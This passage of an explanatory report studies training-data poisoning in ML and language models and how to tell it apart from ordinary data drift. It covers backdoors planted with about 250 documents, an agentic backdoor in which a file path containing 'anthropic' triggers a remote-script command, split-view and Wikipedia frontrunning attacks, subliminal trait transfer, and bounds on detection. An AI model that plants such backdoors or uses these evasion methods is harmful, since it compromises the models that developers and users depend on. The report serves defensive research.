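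The guidance treats poisoned data and drift as separate risks. It recommends using algorithms to find and remove statistically unusual examples before training to address poisoning, and regularly retraining on the latest data to address drift. The company's 500 files are both unusual and recent, so the company can't follow both recommendations, since it would have to remove the files and also train on them.

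The agencies call it crucial to tell poisoning from drift, but they rely mainly on their rule that abrupt change suggests an attack. Their examples of drift don't fit that rule very well. They mention a data feed that switches from miles to kilometers, a new type of malware, and a merger that changes which employees use which data. Each could cause an abrupt change. The switch to kilometers, for example, would raise every distance value by about 61% at once.

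Records of origin would be more useful in such cases. If every distance from one supplier changed by exactly the same factor on the day the supplier updated its software, a change of units would be a much better explanation than an attack. The drift section of the guidance recommends tracking new data elements so that a company can identify which ones are causing the drift, but it doesn't suggest using their origin to look for an attacker.

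The agencies also suggest that companies require suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. Such a certificate can't cover pollution that nobody has discovered yet.

### Tracing a mistake back to the training data

Once an attack has succeeded, an investigator has something that was missing before: an input that the model got wrong. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, describe a way to find the training examples responsible. Let xₐ be the misclassified input, yₐ the wrong answer, F the model and ℓ its loss. The method gradually eliminates innocent examples:

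1. For each training example, compute how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model tried to forget that example. Forgetting here means giving every class equal probability.
2. Split the examples into two groups according to these changes, using k-means.
3. Make the model forget one group while keeping its answers on the rest of the training data. Call the result F⁻.
4. If ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ) ≤ ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ), the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without that group. Mark the group as innocent and set it aside.
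5. Split the remaining examples and repeat until there is no innocent group left to remove.

In one test, the loss for the wrong answer originally averaged 0.61. It fell to 0.39 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 8.81 when it forgot a polluted one, so the two groups were easy to tell apart.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on three clean-label attacks, including the malware attack of Severi and colleagues. At least 98.4% of the examples it identified were polluted, and it found at least 96.8% of all the polluted examples. Tracing the malware attack through 600,000 training files took about an hour. Only 2% of the examples that spectral signatures flagged in the same attack were polluted.

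The method was also hard to evade. In one test, the attacker moved the polluted images closer to clean ones in the space the method uses to group images. The attack's success rate fell from 86% to 20%, and 96% of the examples the method identified were still polluted.

The researchers also tested whether the method would wrongly attribute other errors to poisoned training data. It did not do so for any of the 500 ordinary errors and 2,000 evasion attacks they tested. They reason that an ordinary error depends on much of the training set, so forgetting either group should affect it.

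This reasoning may fail for the company's 500 files. Suppose a malware author switches to the new compiler with no intent to fool the classifier, and the classifier lets the malware through because of the compiler's version number. The method would probably trace the mistake to the 500 files whether or not an attacker had uploaded them. The trace would be correct in both cases, but it would not show whether anyone had meant the files to cause the mistake.

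The upload log would then link the files to the accounts that uploaded them. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a misclassified input to make an innocent supplier look guilty. They say investigators need reliable records of origin before assigning blame, and that a person should confirm the result.

### Honest sources that look guilty

In federated learning, the server has only the updates that clients send, so it has to trace a mistake to a client instead of an example. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, give each client i a score:

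sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ

Here x is the misclassified input, y the wrong answer, wₜ the shared model in round t, gᵢₜ the client's update in that round, and αₜ the size of the training step. A high score means the client's updates pushed the model toward the mistake.

An honest client can also score highly if most of its examples have the label y, because its updates make the model more likely to answer y for any input. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score using a random input in place of x. A client with many examples of y tends to score highly on both, while an attacker scores highly only with x.

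On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, the original score alone wrongly flagged 11 to 13% of the honest clients. Using both scores wrongly flagged none. An adapted version of Shan and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 13 to 23%, even though it had access to the clients' data. The malicious clients in these tests used wrong labels.

The comparison with a random input might not protect an honest client whose data are new. If one client were the first to have files from the new compiler, its updates would make the model more likely to accept malware with the new version number but would have little effect on a random input. The method treats this pattern as evidence that a client is malicious.

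### Tracing the behavior of language models

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to language models, with mixed results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a trigger in 5% of the 5,000 examples used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Methods based on gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar, but a method that also used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for models that write code. It makes a fingerprint of the suspicious code a model has produced and uses it to find the training data responsible, without computing gradients.

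Tracing is now fast enough for large datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. It also studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, scoring each training example by comparing its gradient with those of the harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another. Scores like these can help a company decide which data to leave out, but they are too unreliable to identify which supplier was at fault.

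## What changes when the training data is web text?

An attacker needs to change very little web text compared with how much changes anyway. In 2025, researchers implanted a hidden behavior in language models by adding about 250 documents, and that number was enough whether the training set held 6 billion or 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By comparison, spam and propaganda pages arrive by the million. Web text also has no separate labels, so the definition of feature pollution doesn't quite fit it.

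### Text that supplies its own labels

The first stage in building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it copied from the web. For a document with tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, training lowers

loss = −log q(w₂ | w₁) − log q(w₃ | w₁, w₂) − … − log q(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. Each token is the label for the text before it, and then becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

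Much of the idea of feature pollution still applies. Web text has no assigned labels, so an attacker can only change the text, and a reviewer can't look for labels that contradict their inputs. A change is still an attack, rather than drift, only if someone planted the text to influence training.

The requirement that labels be correct is harder to apply to web text. If a web page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is the correct next token for that page but is factually wrong. Virtual drift is also harder to distinguish from real drift. Suppose an attacker posts documents in which nonsense follows a rare string. If no earlier document contained the string, the change is expansionary virtual drift, like the new version number in the example of the 500 files. If a few earlier documents contained the string followed by ordinary text, the attacker has changed p(y | x),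 which is real drift.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs to pollute a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 polluted documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

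Each polluted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 polluted documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

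The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The smallest polluted fraction that worked for Severi and colleagues against malware classifiers was about 1,500 times larger.

The counting classifier from the malware example suggests why the number of polluted documents matters more than their share. Doubling the other files in both classes would not have changed how strongly it associated the new version number with harmless files. Similarly, training on clean documents that don't contain the trigger does little to make a language model unlearn what follows the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

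Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the polluted share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many polluted examples the model had been trained on. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the examples are requests paired with answers. In that case the attack aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to its success.

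These are simple behaviors, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study from October 2026, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then used clean data to turn them into agents that write computer commands. They hid the attacker's instruction in pretraining text that looked like software developers' notes. Whenever a file path contained "anthropic", the agent was supposed to produce a command that runs a remote script. With 0.1% of the pretraining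 text polluted, the backdoor survived in the two larger models when the documents stated the rule outright. Documents that only demonstrated the behavior were much less effective. The polluted models never produced the command on ordinary requests.

The largest model produced it for 92.7% of the test prompts, but the researchers made 32 attempts per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt worked. If every attempt had the same chance p, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p is about 8%. That rate is still dangerous in an agent that runs thousands of times a day. But the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough. 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, about 600 times what Souly and colleagues used.

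### Why tests of the whole corpus miss them

Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens, so that 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents, and an engineer compares two collections of that size with the KS test. The KS distance can be no larger than the polluted fraction, apart from chance variation, so with n documents in each collection, the number of polluted documents needed for an alarm, P, is

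P = √(n · ln(2/α))

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm requires about 1.92√n documents, where n is the size of the collection. That is 31,000 documents here, while the attacker needs 250. A test of a single, well-chosen attribute would detect 250 documents only in a collection of about 17,000 or fewer. Larger collections favor the attacker, because the number of documents needed for an alarm grows with the square root of the collection's size, while the number needed for the attack stayed the same at every size tested. Reading a sample doesn't help much either, since someone who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

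Counting strings is far more sensitive, as it was for version numbers. But new products, politicians and jokes also bring new strings, so the engineer gets a very long list with the trigger somewhere on it. An attacker can also choose a trigger that isn't new, such as a company's name in a file path.

A filter that judges documents one at a time might do better, at least against crude attacks. Several hundred random tokens are easy to recognize, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their documents would get past the quality filters that companies use. Fluent text is harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes polluted fine-tuning examples that looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject. The researchers tried three detectors of unusual text, set to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the share that was polluted. They also had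 a language model judge each example's quality and safety. Most versions of these filters found no polluted examples.

Another approach is to look for groups of related documents. Polluted examples have to influence training together, so *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, looks for patterns they share. It suppressed attacks in 19 different set-ups without being given the polluted fraction. But it also removed examples from collections that contained no attack. The paper warns that a shared pattern is not always malicious; a news agency's photos, for example, also share patterns.

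### Two ways into a web dataset

This matters only because an attacker doesn't have to guess which pages a company will collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed two ways around this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

The first, split-view poisoning, exploits the fact that many image collections are published as lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images again. If the domain that hosts an image expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten collections. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, because the domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

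To check whether this was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on that copy. The model misclassified the chosen image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time. The attacker couldn't change the captions, so this meets NIST's definition of a clean-label attack. It probably isn't feature pollution in the strict sense, since a caption written for the old image may not be true of the new one.

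The second way, frontrunning, works on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but companies train on snapshots of the whole site, and an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its page stays in that snapshot for good. The software that makes the snapshot works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach article i:

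tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of this snapshot, and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times for the previous one. If the previous snapshot reached an article nine hours after it started, this one probably will too. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues combined these predictions with data on how quickly editors undo changes, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. These figures ignore the blocks that Wikipedia would surely impose on anyone who tried to edit so many pages.

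*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) objects that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. But a small source can be enough if the number of documents matters rather than their share. In a set of 260 million documents, 0.067% is about 174,000, and 6.5% of those is about 11,000. The paper also studies a broader attack, in which the attacker adds content to other people's websites, and presents a method for measuring how much of that content remains after crawling and filtering.

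### Defenses, and what happened next

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers counter split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash of every image, so that a downloader can discard any image that has changed. They proposed countering frontrunning by visiting articles in random order, or by holding back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

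Six of the collections have since added hashes, and the most popular downloading program can now check them. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. But three large collections released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

Hash checks also reject images that have changed for innocent reasons. The researchers had the original images from a 2018 collection of 3.3 million. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the other 1.8 million. Requiring matching hashes keeps out images an attacker has swapped in, but also loses 62% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can make a polluted image that passes the check.

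Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the attack. Their method is one of the few attempts to separate attack from drift in real data. They looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In the 2018 collection, they found one such domain by comparing how the images looked. It belonged to a speculator who showed an advertisement in place of every image. They found two more by comparing hashes, but those owners had only let the registration lapse and then re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed, but none of the several thousand domains the researchers sampled looked malicious. Knowing who owned each domain helped them explain changes they could not explain from the images alone.

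### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
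3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest.
5. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often than before. No answer in the data is wrong, since any number can validly continue a random list.

The original explanation applies only when the teacher and student start from the same weights. A one-layer example shows why. Suppose both models start with weights w₀, training changes the teacher's weights to w₀ + d, and a model with weights w outputs w · x for an input x. If the student takes one training step of size β to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by 2β(d · x)x. The part of this change along d is proportional to (d · x)², which can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or stays where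 it is, whatever the input is about. In two large networks with different starting weights, the same weight can have different functions, so copying the teacher's outputs doesn't necessarily copy the trait.

Later findings differ on when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small adjustment to each weight matrix. The adjustment's rank determines how complex it can be. They tried to pass on a preference for wolves to a student model. The student named wolves 9% of the time before training, and afterward 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. At rank 32, removing the instructions used in training cut the rate from 50% to 13%.

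*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), however, found the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model. The effect also appeared between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students named the animal more readily than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

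One of their experiments replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. In one family of models, this preserved 40 to 92% of the effect. A drift test that compares number frequencies could in principle detect such a change, if the engineer had lists from the same teacher without the trait. In another family only 5 to 36% remained, so the rest of the signal must lie in how the numbers relate to the prompt or to each other.

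The effect occurs with text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18 when the text contradicted it. The paper concludes that filtering by content is not enough, but that recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for bad traits may still work.

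In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to find the responsible data by comparing the gradient of each example with that of the unwanted answer. For one model and a preference for dogs, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens alone produced the whole effect. The method worked less well for elephants, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Scoring whole examples instead of tokens was less reliable still, and in one of the three models it hardly worked except for dogs. Engineers also have to suspect a particular preference before they can use the method to search for its cause.

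Even a successful search would not show whether the transfer was intended. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that it could happen by accident or be a form of data poisoning. Companies often train models on text from other models, and the web contains more and more text produced with chatbots, so any trait in that text could spread without anyone planning it.

Machine-written text also makes other attacks harder to notice. If its share of a collection of 260 million documents rises by one percentage point between two crawls, the increase is 2.6 million documents, about 10,000 times the 250 an attacker needs. If chatbots favor certain words, the frequencies of those words will shift across the whole collection, and a drift test will raise an alarm each time this happens.

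### Spam that ends up in the vocabulary

Spam is deliberate, but spammers usually want to attract customers or influence search engines rather than train a model. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how much spam a company has collected. Before pretraining, a program builds the model's vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the text, so the vocabulary is a rough record of what the text contained.

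The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 1,660 Chinese tokens of more than two characters. A panel of experts judged 46.6% of them polluted. Gambling phrases made up 27.7% and adult content 13.2%. The polluted share was 1% for the Chinese model Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated frequencies from each token's position in the vocabulary, since common phrases tend to get earlier positions. On mC4, a public collection of web text, they estimated that 3.1% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.1%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to a single adult film actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. When they mixed such pages into another collection at that share and built a new vocabulary, the actress's name was close to its position in GPT-4o's. OpenAI hasn't published the data, so the estimate remains unconfirmed.

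This spam did harm even though nobody seems to have aimed it at a model. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones. The spam also appeared on respectable pages. One news site in mC4 had gambling phrases above and below ordinary articles, with one phrase appearing 67 times. A rare phrase repeated across unrelated sites is usually an advertisement, though an engineer who found one might reasonably suspect a trigger.

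### Propaganda that may be aimed at chatbots

The purpose is less clear for the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, a report on an audit by the media-rating company NewsGuard, says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* calls the tactic "LLM grooming", the mass production of false stories to influence what language models write. The organization inferred this purpose partly because the sites were so awkward to use that human readers didn't seem to be the intended audience. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that German journalists who analyzed the German version reached the same conclusion.

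If the aim is to influence training, this is close to feature pollution. But many chatbots also search the web to answer questions, so a false story can reach an answer without having been in the training data. NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in more than 33% of cases. Seven of them cited the network's articles directly, which suggests that search played a part.

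Two studies from late 2026 also point to search. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants find sources. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI tested two models on contested topics that mainstream media had hardly covered. Both repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers, because those sites were often the only ones the models could find.

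A company should be able to stop the effect of this kind of exposure at once by changing which sites its chatbot searches. If the text has already influenced a model's weights, that influence is much harder to remove. The citations can't rule this out, because a model doesn't cite its training data.

People who plant false information on the web sometimes announce what they are doing. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum, founded in January 2026, whose 46,000 followers discuss how to feed false information to AI systems. One false story, that Donald Trump had died of rabies, reached an AI search summary. An engineer who found that story in a training set could look up the forum and learn why someone had written it.

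## Is there a limit to what any test can show?

Yes, because the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different attack and drift look to the defender. In the example of the 500 files, that distance is zero, so no test of the files can do better than random guessing. A 2025 proof that defenders can detect any effective poisoning attack doesn't remove this limit, because the proof covers only comparisons between polluted data and data in which nothing else has changed. A company whose data drift can't make that comparison.

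### Triggers that are ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues, who built the feature-strength detector, argue that a planted trigger is just another feature of the data. In one of their two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, they generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto photos of cats. Models trained on these photos were then more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a photo of something else. The pasted hats looked somewhat artificial, but better editing could presumably fix that. The labels were still correct, and any large collection could plausibly include a few cats in hats.

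The other example involves no tampering with the training data. A model trained on the ordinary ImageNet photos tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a small tennis ball to a picture, and anyone who knows this can use the ball as a trigger. Other researchers had found that deer antlers work in much the same way on CIFAR-10.

A detector that searches for small patterns with a strong influence on the model should report both the hat and the ball. It needs a further assumption about clean photos or attackers to report only the hat. Classical statistics has good methods for removing bad data, but they require knowing the rough shape of the clean data's distribution, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

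Khaddaj and colleagues go through the assumptions behind existing defenses and find a way for each to fail:

- Some defenses assume that polluted examples form a separate group in the representation, which an attacker can prevent.
- Some assume that the trigger is small or simple, which a hat is not.
- Some assume that training on polluted examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, but correctly labeled examples may well improve it.
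- Some assume that a model can do without any feature found in only a few examples, but many useful features are rare. The mark of a new compiler is one of them at first.

They justify their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature, by arguing that if some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that one instead, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted trigger first. This makes sense for someone who wants a model without weaknesses, but it means no longer trying to find out who put the feature there.

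### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an attack has to achieve. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single one. Much as in Transcendent, the p-value p(x, y; D) is the share of examples, among the training set D and the new example (x, y), that fit their labels no better than x fits y. A label is plausible at level ε if its p-value is above ε. If the data are exchangeable, the correct label is plausible with probability at least 1 − ε.

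Let D be the clean training set and D′ the same set after the attack. The attacker adds a trigger to an input whose correct label is y, producing t, and wants the answer y′. Esfandiari and colleagues call the attack effective at level r if

p(t, y′; D) < r and p(t, y′; D) < p(t, y; D)

p(t, y′; D′) > r, while p(t, z; D′) ≤ r for every other label z

The attacker's answer is implausible on clean data and fits it worse than the correct answer does, but it is the only plausible answer on polluted data.

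Their Conformal Separability Test checks an input as follows:

1. Train one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data.
2. Compute the p-value of every label for this input under each model.
3. For each label, keep the smaller of the two p-values.
4. Take the largest of the numbers kept. If it is no higher than ε, no label is plausible under both models, and the test flags the input.

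Suppose the security company checks a malicious file that has the trigger. Under the clean model, the p-values are 0.60 for "malicious" and 0.02 for "harmless". Under the other model, they are 0.01 and 0.50. The smaller p-value is 0.01 for "malicious" and 0.02 for "harmless". The larger of these two is 0.02, which is below ε = 0.05, so the test flags the file.

The proof follows mostly from the definition. If an attack is effective at level r, the attacker's answer is the only plausible label under one model and is implausible under the other, so the test always flags the input at that level. For an ordinary input and two clean training sets, the correct label is plausible under both models with probability at least (1 − ε)². The test therefore flags at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of ordinary inputs, or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. This calculation assumes that the two models' results are independent, which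 is doubtful because both models receive the same input. Without that assumption, the limit rises only slightly, to 2ε, or 10%.

An attack can also succeed without being effective at a low level. If the correct label keeps a p-value of 0.2 after the attack, the defender has to raise ε to 0.2 to be sure of detecting the attack, which raises the limit on false alarms to 36%.

In the main experiments, the researchers put a small patch on training images and gave them the attacker's label. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and tested 500 images with the patch and 500 without. The table gives the results for ε = 0.1.

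| Images | Polluted fraction | Attack success rate | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 47.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 2% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.1% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The smallest fractions understate the total number of altered images, because the researchers chose new images to alter in each pass through the training data. The test missed fewer inputs as the attack became more successful, which the theory predicts.

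Only one of their experiments used correctly labeled pollution. They used the gradient matching attack to pollute 1.1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained 100 pairs of clean and polluted models. The attack succeeded 35% of the time. At ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacked images and raised false alarms on 3% of the others.

### Change or attack?

The limit on false alarms holds only if the clean data are exchangeable, and drift breaks exchangeability too. If last month's files differ systematically from this month's, their order carries information. Esfandiari and colleagues mention that other researchers use conformal prediction to detect shifts in data for this reason. A flagged input is therefore evidence that the suspect data are polluted or that something else has changed, but it doesn't show which.

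Real drift can even satisfy their definition of an effective attack. In the earlier example, antivirus companies start to count advertising software as malware. For one of these programs, "harmless" is the only plausible label under last month's model, and "malicious" is the only plausible label under this month's. No label is plausible under both, so the test flags the program. The definition refers to an attacker's preferred answer, but its two conditions can be met without an attacker.

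The 500 files cause a similar problem. The test would probably not flag them, because "harmless" is plausible for them under both models. It might flag malware with the new version number, but it would do so in both histories.

The low false-alarm rates don't resolve this objection, because the researchers made the suspect training set by adding pollution to the clean one, so the attack was the only systematic difference between them. One result suggests that unfamiliar inputs can cause alarms. When the researchers polluted none of the CIFAR-10 training data, the test still flagged 9.8% of the images with the patch. The two training sets were identical, so this can happen only when no label is plausible under the model. The patch was unfamiliar to the model, as images from a new camera might be.

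Esfandiari and colleagues don't test whether drift sets off their detector. They also leave open how much clean data the test needs. Nor do they settle whether an attacker could succeed with examples that are individually distributed like clean ones, for example by changing only their order and frequency.

### A bound on every test

A test is a rule that raises an alarm for some observations and not for others. Let S be the set of observations that raise an alarm. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference that any such set can achieve:

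TV = max over S of P(S | attack) − P(S | drift)

The false-alarm rate is P(S | drift), and the miss rate is 1 − P(S | attack). Adding them gives

false alarms + misses = 1 − (P(S | attack) − P(S | drift)) ≥ 1 − TV

If the total variation (TV) distance is 0.3, a test with 10% false alarms must miss at least 60% of attacks. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) states the same bound for polluted and clean data in terms of the average of the two error rates, which is at least 1/2 − TV/2. A test built with exact knowledge of both distributions can reach this limit.

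Suppose an attacker picks and edits programs so that the resulting files have exactly the distribution that a compiler update would produce. The distance between the two distributions is then zero, so a test's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 1. For example, a test that flags 10% of compiler updates will catch at most 10% of attacks. A faster computer wouldn't help, and neither would training a model on the files and inspecting it, because any calculation on the files would have the same distribution of results in both cases.

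If the imitation is imperfect, the company has a chance of detecting the pollution, and that chance grows with the number of polluted files. Suppose editing leaves a trace in one file out of 1,000, and genuine files never have it. For a single file the distance is 0.001. For 500 files it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39, and for 5,000 it is more than 0.99. The company would still have to know what trace to look for.

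Detecting an attack can be much harder when the defender doesn't know what form it takes, as Pichler and colleagues show with a theorem about detectors that have to work against every possible attack. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to take any of a trillion values, and the attacker secretly restricts the data to a thousandth of those values. The two distributions are almost completely different, with a total variation distance of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. But a defender who doesn't know which thousandth the attacker chose sees only ordinary values until some of them begin to repeat. According to the theorem, a detector needs at least about 40,000 examples to reach an average error rate of 10%. If the number of possible values is infinite, no amount of data guarantees better results than guessing.

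Images have an enormous number of possible values. Pichler and colleagues calculate that, for the same error rate and distance, a detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for images like those in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For a table of census records, it would need at least about a billion. These minimums are for the worst case over every possible kind of clean data and attack. They rule out a detector that assumes nothing about the data or the attack, but Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out detectors for particular attacks.

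A small simulation shows how an attacker can exploit a known test. The defender summarizes each example as a single number and applies a KS test to these numbers. The attacker shifts the inputs and changes their labels so that the class boundary moves but the distribution of the summary stays the same. With about half of 150 examples polluted, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, so the pollution went undetected. A different summary would have revealed the attack, but the attacker could have evaded that one too.

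### Backdoors planted by the trainer

Cryptographers have proved stronger results about undetectable backdoors, but in a different setting. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. For certain types of model, the bank cannot feasibly find the backdoor even with the training data and all the model's parameters, if some standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

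That limit applies to tests with limited computing time, so a test with unlimited time might still succeed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) rules this out for a large class of networks. Its backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, so by the bound above, no test of the models can do much better than guessing.

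In both cases the attacker carries out the training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who can leave the data alone and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. They suspect that a backdoor planted through polluted data would usually be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. Later attacks have evaded that method, so their suspicion now has less support.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for some data poisoning. If an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and does so only through the labels of training examples, the training procedure must be able to learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has the same number of examples, marked as triggers or not, can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko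 found no rule that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

Feature pollution seems to fall outside this theorem. Its labels are correct, so the information about the trigger has to come through the inputs, and Kaneko excludes inputs designed around the secret rule. The theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples of triggers, and the security company doesn't know whether it has any.

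### What restores a difference

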